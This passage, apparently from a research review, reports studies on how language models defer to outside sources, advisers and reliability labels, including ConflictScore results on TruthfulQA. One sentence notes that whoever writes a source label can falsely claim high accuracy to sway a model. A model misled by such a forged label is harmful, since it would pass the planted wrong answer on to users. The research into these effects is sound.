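The harness lowered performance under helpful advice by 17 points, nearly all of the 20 that the advice had added. In effect, it protected the models mostly by making them ignore the adviser. The formula may explain why. If λ starts at 0.5, a first rating of *v* above zero raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v². A model that succeeds 70% of the time unaided will then follow the adviser only if it rates the recommended action at about 0.9 or higher. Shopping and code tasks involve a single decision, so the adviser cannot build trust over time.

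### Labelling sources as reliable or unreliable

If models have poor priors or fail to use them, a developer could put a judgement of each source's reliability into the prompt, most simply as a percentage. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the prompt described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed the wrong answer 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of the time respectively. A Claude model followed it about equally often at 20% and 50% (2.6% and 2.1% of the time), but 20.3% of the time at 90%. The stated percentage had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B.

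It is reasonable for a model to follow a source more when its stated accuracy is higher, since the model has no way to verify that the source's answer is wrong. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by 27, and one that is right 20% of the time should slightly lower them. How often a model should switch also depends on the probability it gave its own answer beforehand. The danger is that anyone who can write the label can falsely claim 90% accuracy.

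Low percentages work less well. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, the two models that moved towards a predictor that was supposedly never right also moved further for a stated accuracy of 1% than for 5%. One of them was a Gemma model. The results may be compatible, because that study measured changes in probability, and a model can become less sure of its answer without switching to another one.

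Developers can also have the model produce the label itself. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet's reliability before reconsidering their answer, the correlation between reliability and the size of the change rose from about 0.03 to 0.09. Asking models to combine their own view with the new evidence in proportion to its reliability also helped, but the models then gave up correct answers more often.

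Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tried a similar step with text from real web searches. Their method breaks a model's answer into separate claims, checks each against ten retrieved documents, and tells the model where the documents disagree so that it can answer again. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the researchers also had a model assess how trustworthy each document was, accuracy reached 85.19%, a further gain of one or two questions out of about 800.

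That was a preliminary experiment on one model, and the documents came from the top of Google's results, where few sources may have been bad enough for a label to matter. The method still failed on a question where a source's quality did matter. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It changed its answer after learning that the documents disagreed, because four documents it called authoritative stated that chewing gum was illegal too.
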